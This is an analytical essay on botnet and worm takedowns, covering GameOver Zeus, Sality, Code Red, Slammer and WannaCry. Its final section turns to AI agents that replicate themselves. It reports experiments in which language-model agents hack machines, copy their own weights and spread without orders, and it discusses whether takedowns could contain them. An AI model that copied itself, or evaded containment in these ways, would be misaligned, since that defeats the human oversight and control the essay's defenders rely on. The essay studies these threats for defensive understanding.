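The simplest defence of takedowns is that even a temporary interruption has value. When the hosting firm McColo went offline in 2008, spam fell by as much as two-thirds, then returned to normal once the botnets found other hosts. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) gives the government's figure of more than 25,000 attack commands for Kimwolf. The botnet started in October 2025, so it averaged at least 150 a day before the March seizure. A week without Kimwolf could have spared victims about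 a thousand attacks, unless its customers hired another botnet. Some victims had lost more than a million dollars.

Defenders also argue that operators have to spend time and money rebuilding. Kimwolf's redesign supports this, but it also made the next takedown harder. David Dittrich, whose 2012 study of takedowns Ife and colleagues summarise, expected this contest between defenders and operators to make takedowns steadily more difficult and expensive. Whether an operator gives up before defenders do depends on how profitable the botnet is, which none of these studies measured.

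The benefits to victims are more certain. A sinkhole can identify infected connections, as it did for Torpig, and the owners can then clean their machines even if the operator returns. Takedowns can also produce information about the people responsible, though this may not have been decisive with Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity had named the suspect three weeks before the March seizure, and investigators say they connected him to the botnet through account, payment and messaging records.

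Takedowns seem worthwhile when defenders choose their targets carefully and warn the victims, even if the botnet comes back. Targeting command servers was an effective way to interrupt botnets, often for weeks and sometimes for years, but it was much less effective at ending them while a capable operator remained free. An arrest could end a botnet because rebuilding it took human work. If AI agents could rent servers, find new machines and rewrite their own code without help, an arrest would no longer have the same effect.

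## Botnets without a central server

Operators who kept losing command servers had good reason to try doing without them. The first two versions of Zeus, a program for stealing banking passwords, relied on central servers, which the security industry learned to track and block routinely. In the third version, which appeared in September 2011 and became known as GameOver Zeus, infected machines passed data to one another. According to Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues in *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, its makers apparently wanted to escape the blocking. Like Mozi, such a peer-to-peer botnet has no single server that defenders can seize to silence every bot, but it still needs an operator to write the orders.

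### How an order spreads

Each bot keeps a peer list, a list of addresses for some other infected machines, its neighbours. It contacts them at regular intervals (every 30 minutes in GameOver Zeus) to check that they are still online, collect more addresses and fetch any newer orders. The operator therefore needs to give an order to only a few machines. Their neighbours fetch it at the next check, then the neighbours' neighbours, until it has reached most of the network. A defender watching one bot receive the order sees it arrive from another victim's computer.

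Most bots sit behind firewalls or home routers, so they can fetch orders but can't serve them to other bots. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) used crawlers, programs that ask one bot after another for its peer list. Of the bots the crawlers found, 60 to 87% couldn't be reached from outside. These bots have to contact one of the reachable minority to get any new information.

Orders that pass through strangers' computers are easy to tamper with. Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in 2007, had no protection against this, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could send its bots a program and have them run it. Later operators added digital signatures. The operator signs each order with a private key, which is a secret number, and every bot carries a matching public key that can check signatures but not produce them. Any bot can then pass along orders that only the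 holder of the private key could have written.

Rossow and colleagues found that every peer-to-peer botnet active in November 2012 used signed orders. In some, an outsider could record a genuine order and resend it later, but nobody without the key could write a new one. Signing stops defenders from ordering the bots to uninstall themselves, but it also concentrates all authority in one key. Unlike agents that decide together, the bots have no part in choosing what they do, and if the key holder disappears, no machine in the network can start issuing orders instead.

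### Eleven botnets in November 2012

The same researchers tried to measure every peer-to-peer botnet then active. They found eleven networks from four malware families. Besides crawling, they placed sensors in seven of the networks. A sensor is a computer that poses as a bot, gets its address onto other bots' peer lists and waits for them to contact it, so it can also detect machines behind firewalls.

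| Malware | Separate networks | Addresses found by crawling in 24 hours | Addresses that contacted a sensor in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 1 | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 1 | 2,113 | 95,809 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | 4 | 1,154,329 | 1,403,749 |
| GameOver Zeus | 1 | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, version 1 | 3 | 47,601 | Not measured |
| Kelihos, version 3 | 1 | 15,017 | Not measured |

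The ZeroAccess totals are sums across separate networks, so they may count some addresses twice. The other counts are also inflated because machines change addresses, as they did in Torpig. GameOver Zeus gave each machine a lasting identification number, and the sensor recorded only about 140,000 of these numbers across 193,495 addresses.

Crawling was least accurate for Sality. Its bots shared only the addresses of reachable machines, one at a time, and the crawlers found less than 3% of the addresses that the sensors recorded. An earlier estimate from crawling alone could therefore have missed nearly the whole botnet. GameOver Zeus resisted crawlers by automatically blocking any address that contacted its bots too often. This slowed the researchers down but didn't affect the sensor, which waited for bots to contact it. None of the botnets could completely prevent researchers from counting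 their bots.

### Corrupting the neighbour lists

A defender can cut a bot off from the operator by changing the bot's list of neighbours, without modifying the malware. Peer-to-peer bots have to accept neighbours whose identity they can't verify, because verification would need a central authority to vouch for each machine. A defender's computer can therefore join the network by following the botnet's protocol, then spread false neighbour entries that lead either nowhere or to a sinkhole. A bot whose list contains only sinkholes keeps making its regular checks but never receives another order.

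Reachable bots are easier to contact but harder to keep isolated. In small tests on single machines, Rossow and colleagues found that reachable bots recovered quickly because other bots still had their addresses and contacted them again. A bot behind a firewall could stay isolated forever, since nobody could reach it from outside to restore its address list. Defenders therefore have to corrupt the address lists across the whole network and keep them corrupted while waiting for unreachable bots to make contact. They must also deal with any backup channel that a bot uses when its neighbours fail.

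The researchers built prototypes of these attacks and tested them on the live botnets. Kelihos was relatively easy to sinkhole because a bot would accept a whole new peer list at once. However, its operators often changed the encryption and protocol. ZeroAccess was also weak, and the researchers expected a sustained attack on it to succeed. GameOver Zeus and Sality were much harder to disrupt. GameOver Zeus had backup channels that could undo the isolation. Sality's bots scored each neighbour on how reliably it had responded, and the researchers found no way to remove high-scoring neighbours from the peer lists kept by bots behind firewalls.

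ZeroAccess was nevertheless among the longest-surviving botnet families. Age alone is poor evidence of resilience, because a botnet with a weak design can last for years if nobody attacks it.

### How many machines a network can lose

Corrupting lists takes a lot of preparation. Whether ordinary cleanup would eventually break the network anyway depends on how much loss the network can withstand, which physicists have worked out. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) considers a large network whose machines are linked at random. A large connected cluster can exist only if the machines reached by following a link have, on average, more than two links, because a path needs one link to reach a machine and another to continue past it.

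This average differs from the ordinary mean. A machine with twenty links sits at the end of twenty times as many links as a machine with one, so it deserves twenty times the weight. If *k* is a machine's number of links, the weighted average is

κ = (mean of *k*²) / (mean of *k*).

Now suppose that a share *p* of the machines disappears at random. A surviving machine at the end of a link had, on average, κ − 1 other links, and each of those still leads somewhere with probability 1 − *p*. The network reaches its breaking point when only one onward link remains on average:

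(κ − 1)(1 − *p*) = 1, or *p* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In the simplest random network, every pair of machines is equally likely to be linked. κ is then one more than the mean number of links per machine, so the breaking point is 1 − 1/(mean number of links), as given in *Network resilience* (2020). If machines average ten links each, the network holds together until 90% of the machines are gone.

A botnet "holds together" as long as one large cluster survives, but some machines drop out of that cluster well before the breaking point. If *c* is the mean number of links left per surviving machine, the share *S* of survivors still in the cluster satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*). If machines start with an average of ten links, the cluster still contains over 99% of survivors after half the machines are lost, about 80% after 80% are lost, and about 58% after 85% are lost.

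Cleaning infected machines at random is therefore not very effective against a peer-to-peer botnet. Europol, the European police agency, likewise said that disrupting parts of such a botnet does not necessarily bring down the rest (Kitson, 2026, *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*). The formula may understate the difficulty, because it assumes that bots never replace lost links. In practice, bots look for new neighbours, and newly infected machines join the network. GameOver Zeus gained as many as 25,000 machines on some days.

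Defenders are more likely to succeed if they can choose which machines to remove. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared random losses with the removal of the best-connected nodes first, in networks where most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the Internet, which roughly fits this pattern, would survive the random loss of over 99% of its nodes. When Albert and colleagues removed the best-connected nodes from a map of the Internet, it broke into disconnected pieces after losing about 3% of its nodes. An artificial network of the same general type did so after losing about 18%.

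The contrast between random and targeted removal is much better established than the exact thresholds. Albert and colleagues also reported that an evenly connected random network with four links per machine broke up when 28% of machines were removed, while the formula gives 75% for random removal. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* points out that a network under targeted attack loses much of its main cluster before it reaches the threshold.

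Firewalls leave some bots in real botnets with more links than others, which gives defenders obvious targets that an evenly linked botnet would lack. When Rossow and colleagues crawled the larger Sality network, 8,244 addresses answered, less than 1% of the number that contacted the sensor. The true share is uncertain because both figures count addresses, not machines, but a small minority of machines clearly relayed orders to all the others, and defenders could concentrate on that minority.

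### GameOver Zeus

The group behind GameOver Zeus had two leaders, support staff and more than 20 affiliates, and mainly stole from companies' bank accounts. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, report losses ranging from $10,000 to $6.9 million. The FBI put the total at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The botnet also installed Cryptolocker, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment for the key.

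Its bots distributed new settings to one another every day and new versions of the program every week. They sent stolen data to certain bots that the operators had chosen as proxies, or go-betweens. The proxies forwarded the data through another layer of machines to servers that the group rented from an expensive bulletproof host, and direct commands came back the same way. So although the bots distributed updates among themselves, the group still signed those updates with its own key and collected the stolen data at a central point.

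The peer-to-peer network itself also had a backup. A bot that had received no update for seven days tried a fixed set of addresses, and if these failed, it used a domain-generation algorithm that produced 1,000 names a week. Rossow and colleagues had predicted that sinkholing the botnet would work only temporarily while these backups remained.

The FBI and its partners took control on Friday 30 May 2014, after months of preparation. They began replacing the entries in the bots' peer lists with sinkholes. This stopped the bots from passing updates to one another, but Sandee and colleagues explain that commands could still get through the proxies. Each bot stored up to 20 proxies and switched only when the current one, or the server behind it, stopped answering. The defenders therefore corrupted the proxy lists as well, and needed internet providers' help to make the real proxies unreachable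 so that the bots would switch.

Stopping isolated bots from reconnecting through the backup domains required a court order. Researchers had worked out the rule that generated the domain names and computed the names in advance. The court ordered registries to redirect the domains and internet providers to block the ones ending in .ru. Bots that tried a redirected domain received a new peer list from the defenders, which led them back to the sinkholes.

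Timing mattered because the operators could have used any remaining channel to repair the others. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014), an account by one of the security companies involved, explains that the defenders also took the group's central servers offline to stop the group from regaining control in the first few hours. The Shadowserver Foundation (2014) supplied infrastructure and collected data to help warn victims.

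By July, all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the court-approved substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. Cleanup by victims and internet providers had reduced infections by 31%. In the ten-link network above, a random loss of that size would have left each remaining machine with about seven links, so cleanup alone would hardly have kept orders from spreading.

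The botnet's size is uncertain. When the department announced the operation, it cited estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers, while CrowdStrike counted more than 2 million and called this a lower bound. CrowdStrike had tried to remove duplicates but acknowledged that other researchers' monitoring and interference had left strange traffic in the network.

Investigators also used the group's central organisation against it. Its members coordinated their frauds through a shared web panel, and the FBI traced access to that panel to a personal account in the name of Evgeniy Bogachev. US prosecutors charged Bogachev, a Russian, as an administrator of the botnet. The peer-to-peer network did not protect the group from this, because the evidence came from the servers its members used for their work.

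### Sality

Sality was the other botnet that Rossow and colleagues found hard to disrupt, and it ran for nearly 14 years after their measurements. It appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied or shared them. Its operator added peer-to-peer communication in early 2008. Sality spread without the operator's help, but its only function was to install other programs. The operator chose those programs and sent the bots either the files or a signed list of web addresses where they could find them.

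For its last eight years, Sality mainly delivered EggJagger. When a user copies a cryptocurrency address, this program replaces it with the operator's, so that the user's payment goes to the operator. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that the operator stole at least 12.1 million roubles this way, or about $150,000.

Other attacks show that one person's concerns closely directed the botnet. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sality's bots received a program for flooding a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv. In September 2023, they attacked a Russian cryptocurrency exchange with a program that the operator had finished only seconds before uploading it. CrowdStrike suspects the motive was a personal quarrel, perhaps over a transaction. It may be wrong about motives, but the bots could hardly have chosen these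 targets themselves.

The way Sality spread also made it hard to improve. GameOver Zeus could send its bots a new version every week. CrowdStrike argues that a new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, and would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it. Version 4 corrected a serious flaw in version 3, yet the two networks ran side by side for years with different keys and incompatible protocols, which supports this explanation. Any weakness in how the bots chose their neighbours was therefore permanent.

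On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike, law enforcement agencies and other partners used those weaknesses to isolate the bots. A Sality bot checked its neighbours every 40 minutes, raising the scores of those that answered and eventually dropping those that didn't. CrowdStrike manipulated this check to make bots drop their real neighbours, then filled the empty places with sinkholes. It started with the "super peers", the reachable machines that carried orders to the rest. Bots behind firewalls lost their remaining neighbours when they contacted a sinkhole during a routine check.

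The operator had one way left to deliver programs. Some bots held lists of web addresses from earlier orders and could have fetched new files from those addresses without hearing from a neighbour. Markovic reports that investigators in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized the domains to prevent this.

In 2012, researchers could not dislodge established neighbours from bots behind firewalls, and CrowdStrike now claims to have isolated such bots permanently. That is an advance if it lasts, but the company made the claim about its own operation, within days of carrying it out. Sality was also much smaller by then. CircleID cites Europol's figure of up to one million infected machines at the botnet's peak, compared with about 15,000 receiving programs just before the operation. Success against the smaller botnet doesn't prove that the same method would have worked in 2012.

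### What still needed an operator

In both botnets, the operators had handed some tasks to the infected machines and kept others for themselves.

| Task | GameOver Zeus | Sality |
|---|---|---|
| Infecting new machines | Operators, using hired spammers and other services | Infected files, with no operator |
| Keeping bots in touch | Peer lists, with backup domains | Peer lists |
| Passing on orders | Bots, with proxies for direct commands | Bots |
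| Writing and signing orders | Operators | Operator |
| Supplying new programs | Operators, through the bots | Operator, through the bots or from web servers |
| Receiving the proceeds | Operators' central servers | Operator's cryptocurrency addresses |

Peer-to-peer communication made it much harder to stop orders from reaching bots. Defenders had to study each protocol, join the network and change the peer lists on thousands of machines, whereas seizing a domain might once have been enough. But isolating the bots still worked, because they could not produce their own orders. An isolated GameOver Zeus bot had no orders to follow, much like a Conficker bot whose domain names had been redirected to a sinkhole.

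Isolating an infected computer from the botnet does much less to malware that can work without peers or new commands. CrowdStrike warns that malware installed before the Sality operation remains active. EggJagger could presumably go on diverting a computer owner's payments to the operator until somebody removed it, and infected files could still carry Sality to other machines.

An AI agent could also choose its own programs and targets, so corrupting its list of neighbours might deprive it of information or computing power but not stop it from acting. Defenders have already faced a simpler version of this problem in worms that spread by fixed rules and took no orders.

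## How worms that took no orders were stopped

Self-contained worms, which take no orders, have no command server to seize and no peer lists to corrupt. They are older than the botnets described so far. Defenders got most of the large outbreaks under control within days or weeks, sometimes helped greatly by mistakes and limits in the worms' code.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 computers, Robert T. Morris released a worm that affected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 of them. Spafford explains in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that it could run on only two makes of computer, both using Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It could get in by exploiting either of two flaws in common programs, by guessing passwords, or by taking advantage of machines that accepted logins from one another without a password.

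The worm infected the same machines repeatedly until the copies overloaded them, which made it easy to notice. By the next morning, staff at many sites had captured copies and started analysing them. Researchers at Berkeley published initial steps for halting it by 5 a.m., and patches for all the software flaws followed that evening. Some sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, but this delayed the fixes, which were sent over the same network.

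*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that the worm was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours. Patching stopped it from returning through the software flaws, but a patched machine could still catch it from an infected machine it trusted. Administrators therefore had to clean up their neighbours' machines as well as their own. This worked because the internet was small enough that many experts knew one another and could share fixes by phone and email.

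### Code Red and worms with stop dates

Code Red began spreading on 12 July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, 16 days after Microsoft had released a patch. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, tracked it by monitoring large blocks of unused internet addresses, which receive few connections except from worms and other scans. The first version spread slowly because every copy mistakenly started its random-number generator from the same value, so they all tried the same addresses in the same order. A version without this mistake appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

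Code Red's author had programmed it to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, attack the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then lie dormant. At midnight, as the 19th ended, most copies stopped looking for new machines to infect. The attack failed because it was aimed at a fixed numerical address and, SpaceDaily reports, the webmaster moved the site to a different one.

The pause gave owners twelve days to install the patch, but few hurried to do so. On 1 August the worm started spreading again, and by midnight it had reached about 275,000 addresses. Each copy read the date from its own machine's clock, so a few wrong clocks could have been enough to restart it. The patched share of the original victims rose substantially only after this second outbreak, from 32% to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the affected machines in the United Kingdom but only 13%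 in China.

Other worms had a final stop date instead of a monthly one. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, was programmed to shut down on 1 October 2001. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, was due to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. A copy on a USB drive would also delete itself after infecting three computers. Stuxnet could contact command servers for updates, but its makers designed it to work on networks with no internet connection, where it had to rely on its own rules. Even with these limits, it reached computers far from the plant.

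A worm has a stop date only if its author wanted it to stop, so defenders can't count on finding one. Stuxnet's makers had a particular target and good reason to avoid attention elsewhere, but someone who wants a worm to spread as far as possible has no such reason.

### Why cleaning was not enough

Code Red existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. The machine was still vulnerable, though, and on 19 July the worm was searching for targets so intensively that some computers were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

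A simple model of an epidemic shows how much this matters. Let *i* be the infected share of vulnerable machines, β the rate at which each infected machine would infect others if none of them had the worm yet, and γ the rate at which owners clean infected machines. Then

di/dt = β*i*(1 − *i*) − γ*i*.

The first term is the rate of new infections. It includes 1 − *i* because attacking a machine that is already infected adds no new infection. The second term is the rate of cleaning. Infection levels off when the two rates are equal, at *i* = 1 − γ/β.

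If the infection rate β is 0.5 a day and the cleaning rate γ is 0.1 a day, infection settles at 80% of the vulnerable machines. At that level, owners clean 8% of the vulnerable machines each day and the worm infects another 8%. If owners raise γ to 0.6, the worm loses machines faster than it gains them, even when there are plenty left to infect, and it dies out.

In this model, a cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable again, as a restarted one was with Code Red, but a patched one can no longer be infected. If a share *v* of the machines is still unpatched, only a share *v* − *i* is left to infect, so the infected share settles at *v* − γ/β. In the first example, the worm would die out once owners had patched more than 80% of the machines, even if they cleaned the rest no faster than before.

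Real worms can spread much faster than this. The number of machines infected with Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 27 a day. To stop it by cleaning alone, owners would have had to clean machines within an average of 53 minutes of infection. Many of the infected machines seem to have been office computers that people switched off at night. If each machine restarted once a day, owners would have had to patch more than 96% of them for the worm to die out.

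With 64% patched, about a third of the original machines would be infected at any time in the model. Moore and colleagues counted 143,000 active addresses in the busiest ten minutes between 2 and 16 August, or about 40% of July's total. The model is crude and the patched share changed during those two weeks, but it gives a reasonable idea of why Code Red kept circulating while people restarted and patched their machines.

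### Slammer was faster than its opponents

Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, attacked Microsoft database software. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). By the same calculation as for Code Red, owners would have had to clean each machine within about 12 seconds to stop the growth. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

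Slammer spread so fast because it was simple. The whole worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and fit in a single packet. It sent a complete copy of itself to every address it tried without waiting for a reply, whereas Code Red had to get an answer from each potential victim before sending itself.

Within an hour, many sites were filtering out Slammer's traffic. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) regard this filtering as nearly ideal, since the worm's packets were easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for a particular service) that few people needed. If Slammer had used the port for ordinary websites, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Filtering relieved the congestion but did not reduce the number of infected machines, because it began long after the worm had found almost all of them.

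Slammer also had mistakes in its random-number generator, which limited each copy to trying part of the internet. But the copies started from different values, so together they still covered nearly all of it. The worm's own traffic limited its spread more, because new copies had to compete with existing ones for the same crowded connections.

Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier that would have prevented the Slammer outbreak. Filtering and patching afterwards reduced the worm to a nuisance but did not eliminate it. When a monitoring station came back into service in April 2009, it detected Slammer more often than any other worm.

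### Blaster and Welchia

The Blaster worm appeared on 11 August 2003, less than four weeks after Microsoft published a patch for the Windows flaw it used. At first it doubled roughly every nine minutes. The number of active infected machines peaked within about eight hours. It then halved every 12 hours for around four days as owners patched or disconnected machines and organisations blocked the worm's traffic. Blaster was also designed to flood a Microsoft update site with traffic. F-Secure (2004) notes that Microsoft took the targeted address offline, while the "www" version continued to work.

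A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released Welchia, a worm meant to remove it. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted any copy of Blaster it found, and then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. In the model, this would have raised the cleaning rate and shrunk the vulnerable population as fast as the worm spread, without owners having to act.

Welchia deleted Blaster from many machines, but it remained on them uninvited, often failed to install the patch, and caused significant damage with its own traffic. Removing Blaster might not have made a machine safe, because attackers had been using the flaw for more than two weeks before Blaster arrived. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* recommended completely rebuilding infected machines in case those attackers had left other ways in.

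Blaster was still spreading a year later. Monitoring of about 16 million unused addresses showed up to 4,100 infected addresses a day in August and September 2004, compared with a peak of about 106,000 during the outbreak. About 73% of the later addresses were in small blocks of the internet where the monitoring had found no infection in 2003. Gaps in the monitoring may explain some of these, but the worm had evidently infected new machines as old ones disappeared, rather than just surviving on neglected ones.

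Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2004 that also installed the patch, and said the tool had helped clean 8 million computers that month. The monitored traffic hardly changed. Many of the cleaned machines may have been on networks that the monitors couldn't see, so the true size of the outbreak is very uncertain. Almost two years later, Microsoft's tools were still removing 500 to 800 copies a day, according to *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005).

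### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service. It encrypted victims' files and demanded $300 to restore them. It spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, using an attack program allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency.

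On each new machine, WannaCry first tried to connect to a website with a long, meaningless name. The program exited if the connection succeeded, and otherwise went on to encrypt files and attack other machines. Nobody had registered the name, so the connection normally failed and the worm kept spreading.

MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is an account by Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who registered the domain name that afternoon. His job involved finding unregistered domains used by malware and pointing them to sinkholes, and he had registered several thousand in the previous year. He expected to count WannaCry's victims, but every new copy that could reach his server shut down.

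It took him hours to find this out. Another researcher couldn't get the worm to run, and neither of them knew why. An employee who examined the code then told Hutchins that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins tested this by running WannaCry on his own machine, where nothing happened. He then made the domain unreachable from that machine and ran the worm again, and this time it encrypted his files. TechCentral quotes him as saying that when the domain was registered, "we didn't know that we'd stopped it".

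The check may have been a failed attempt to hide from researchers. They run malware in closed environments, some of which answer every request for a website, even if the site does not exist. A program can request such a site, treat any answer as a sign that it is being studied, and shut down. Hutchins came to favour this explanation over a deliberate kill switch, and Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, also considers it more likely.

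On that reading, defenders benefited from a careless choice by the worm's author, who had WannaCry always test the same name. Necurs, another malicious program, runs a similar test with five random names and exits only if they all lead to the same address, so registering one name would not stop it. Hutchins's routine made it likely that somebody would register WannaCry's name quickly, but it was luck that doing so stopped the worm.

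The kill switch did nothing for people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted, and it worked only on machines that could reach the domain. Cutting a network off from the internet could protect it from outside infection but leave any copy already inside free to spread. A reader's comment under an analysis by Ullrich, of the SANS Technology Institute, warned that if an internet provider or antivirus program blocked the domain as suspicious, WannaCry would carry on as if the domain did not exist.

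WannaCry's domain check was easy to change. Versions with other domain names appeared within days, and researchers stopped at least two of them by registering those names as well. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes one such version, whose domain was receiving about one connection a second on 15 May. People soon also made versions that ignored the result of the check, which registering a domain could not stop.

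### What "stopped" means

Most of the WannaCry circulating in late 2018 had been altered. Over three months, the security company Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' machines, and only 40 involved the original file. Mackenzie examined 2,725 altered versions, which accounted for nearly 98% of the attempts, and found that all of them bypassed the kill switch. The edits seem to have been made directly in the finished program, which suggests that the people who made them lacked the original source code.

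All of the altered versions also contained a damaged copy of the encryption component, so they spread without locking anyone's files. This probably helped them survive, because an owner might never notice the infection, which means a lower cleaning rate in the model. The Morris worm, by contrast, quickly attracted attention by overloading its victims' machines. The broken versions of WannaCry also gave some protection against the original, because WannaCry skips machines that already have it.

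Patching alone did not remove these infections. A patch stops WannaCry from infecting a machine over the network, but a machine that was already infected keeps attacking others until someone cleans it.

The original had not disappeared either. Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the kill-switch domain, said it had prevented about 60 million launches of the ransomware in June 2019 alone. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reports that the company counted 220,648 addresses contacting the domain in one day. These figures include repeated contacts and changing addresses, so neither gives the number of infected machines. They do show that one domain name, which somebody had to keep online, was still partly holding back the outbreak.

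ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* reports 100,000 detections for 2021, a figure apparently from the security company SonicWall. This can't be compared directly with the millions of detections Sophos reported, because each company sees only its own customers. Some companies had stopped tracking WannaCry by then, so a lack of recent figures is weak evidence that it has died out.

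When people say that defenders stopped a worm, they usually mean that it no longer spreads explosively or causes much damage. Eradication is much rarer. The difference may not matter to a hospital whose computers work again, but it matters more if the surviving copies could find a new way to spread. Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry could not do that without human help.

### A fixed set of methods

The causes that halted these worms differed in how far defenders could control them and how long their effects lasted.

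| Cause | Clearest case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Morris | Many owners act slowly or never |
| Filtering traffic | Blaster | Came too late against Slammer, and can block legitimate services |
| Separating networks | Morris | Also delays fixes, and can disable a kill switch |
| Flaws in the worm | First version of Code Red | Somebody may release a corrected version |
| Stop conditions | WannaCry | Depends on the author, and others can remove it |

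Patching had the most lasting effect because none of the worms could adapt to it. Each carried a fixed set of ways into other machines. The Morris worm had four, and Code Red, Slammer and Blaster each relied on a single software flaw. Once owners had closed a worm's ways in, it could keep trying them for years without success. Code Red and Blaster also attacked websites at fixed addresses, so changing or removing the address was enough to defeat those attacks.

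Defenders could learn from one outbreak to the next. eWeek's *Sasser* reports Microsoft's estimate that recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser, a similar worm that appeared in 2004. By then the company had a procedure ready, and it knew within minutes to tell customers to turn on a firewall and install the patch.

The worms improved only when people changed them. People fixed Code Red's random number generation and removed the kill switch from WannaCry. Both changes were small, but the copies already in circulation could not make them. A worm that chose its own methods, like the one Guan and colleagues built, might be able to make such changes itself, and patching any single flaw would then do much less to stop it.

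## What AI copies still depend on when no one sends orders

One argument is that takedowns would fail against AI agents that spread by themselves. On this view, takedowns work because bots need orders from an operator, but copies of an AI agent choose their own steps, so they need no orders.

The first premise fits most of the botnets described so far, including Conficker and GameOver Zeus. But botnets also needed things besides orders. Torpig needed somewhere to deliver stolen passwords, Cutwail needed its database of recipients, and Emotet's bots relied on downloaded updates, which the police used to get into them. Defenders concentrated on cutting off orders because that was usually easiest.

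The second premise is only partly true. An agent copy can work out its next step only while some machine is running the model for it. It also needs a goal, which a person has written in the experiments so far. Defenders can't intercept a goal that each copy already carries, just as they can't intercept the fixed rules of a self-contained worm.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the copies depend on nothing else defenders could take away. Two experiments from 2026 help test this, because the researchers had to provide whatever the copies could not get themselves.

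### A worm that shared its model

Guan and colleagues' worm started each trial from one machine, and none of its targets ran security software. Its model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models. A supporting program divided each attack into stages, recorded what had failed and gave the model advice for the current stage.

Across 33 machines, the worm on average identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and infected 20.4. Copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. But only 44% of attempts to take control succeeded. In about two-thirds of the failures, the worm had chosen a suitable method but made errors in the attack code. It still reached many of the difficult machines because different copies kept retrying them until one got in. On a defended network, each failed attempt could have alerted someone.

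Most of the machines were too weak to run the model, so the copies on them had to send requests to a reasoning node, a machine that runs the model and returns decisions. The researchers intended the worm to turn any captured machine with a suitable GPU into another reasoning node. If one node failed, the copies would switch to another. The researchers therefore claim that the worm has no single point of failure, and that the surviving copies could carry on after defenders disabled any subset of the infected machines.

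The main trials did not test this claim. The researchers needed all 30 of their GPUs to run the 15 trials at once, so they kept the GPUs outside the target network, behind one machine that distributed requests among them. Only the worm's starting machine contacted that machine. Every other copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, which passed them back in the same way until they reached the starting machine. The answers returned by the same route. Disconnecting the starting machine would have cut off every copy from the model.

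This arrangement was a compromise for the trials. Guan and colleagues tested the intended design separately on the network's five GPU machines, giving the worm administrator access and asking it to set up a new reasoning node. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 for an ordinary copy that used someone else's model. In the main trials the worm took control of 70% of the network. If GPU machines were as easy to enter as the rest, and the worm tried once on each, it would have had two or three reasoning nodes supporting about 20 copies.

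The shared model may also explain why the worm grew slowly. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The number of infected machines also grew at a roughly constant rate at first, whereas infections by Code Red and Slammer doubled at regular intervals. Each new copy of those worms added its own capacity to attack. In each trial of this worm, all the copies shared enough computing power for about ten requests at a time, no matter how many copies there were. The small size of the network may also have contributed.

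### Copies that carried their own model

Earlier research had mostly tested the steps of self-replication one at a time. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, had separate tasks for obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing a model on new machines and staying there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. In another team's tests, an older open model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the team had given it access to the destination beforehand.

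In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt the full sequence of breaking into a server, copying a model to it along with the model's supporting software and instructions, and starting the model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new model answered requests. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, no defences and enough computing power to run the model.

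| Model doing the work | Runs, leaving out refusals | Share that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 13% |
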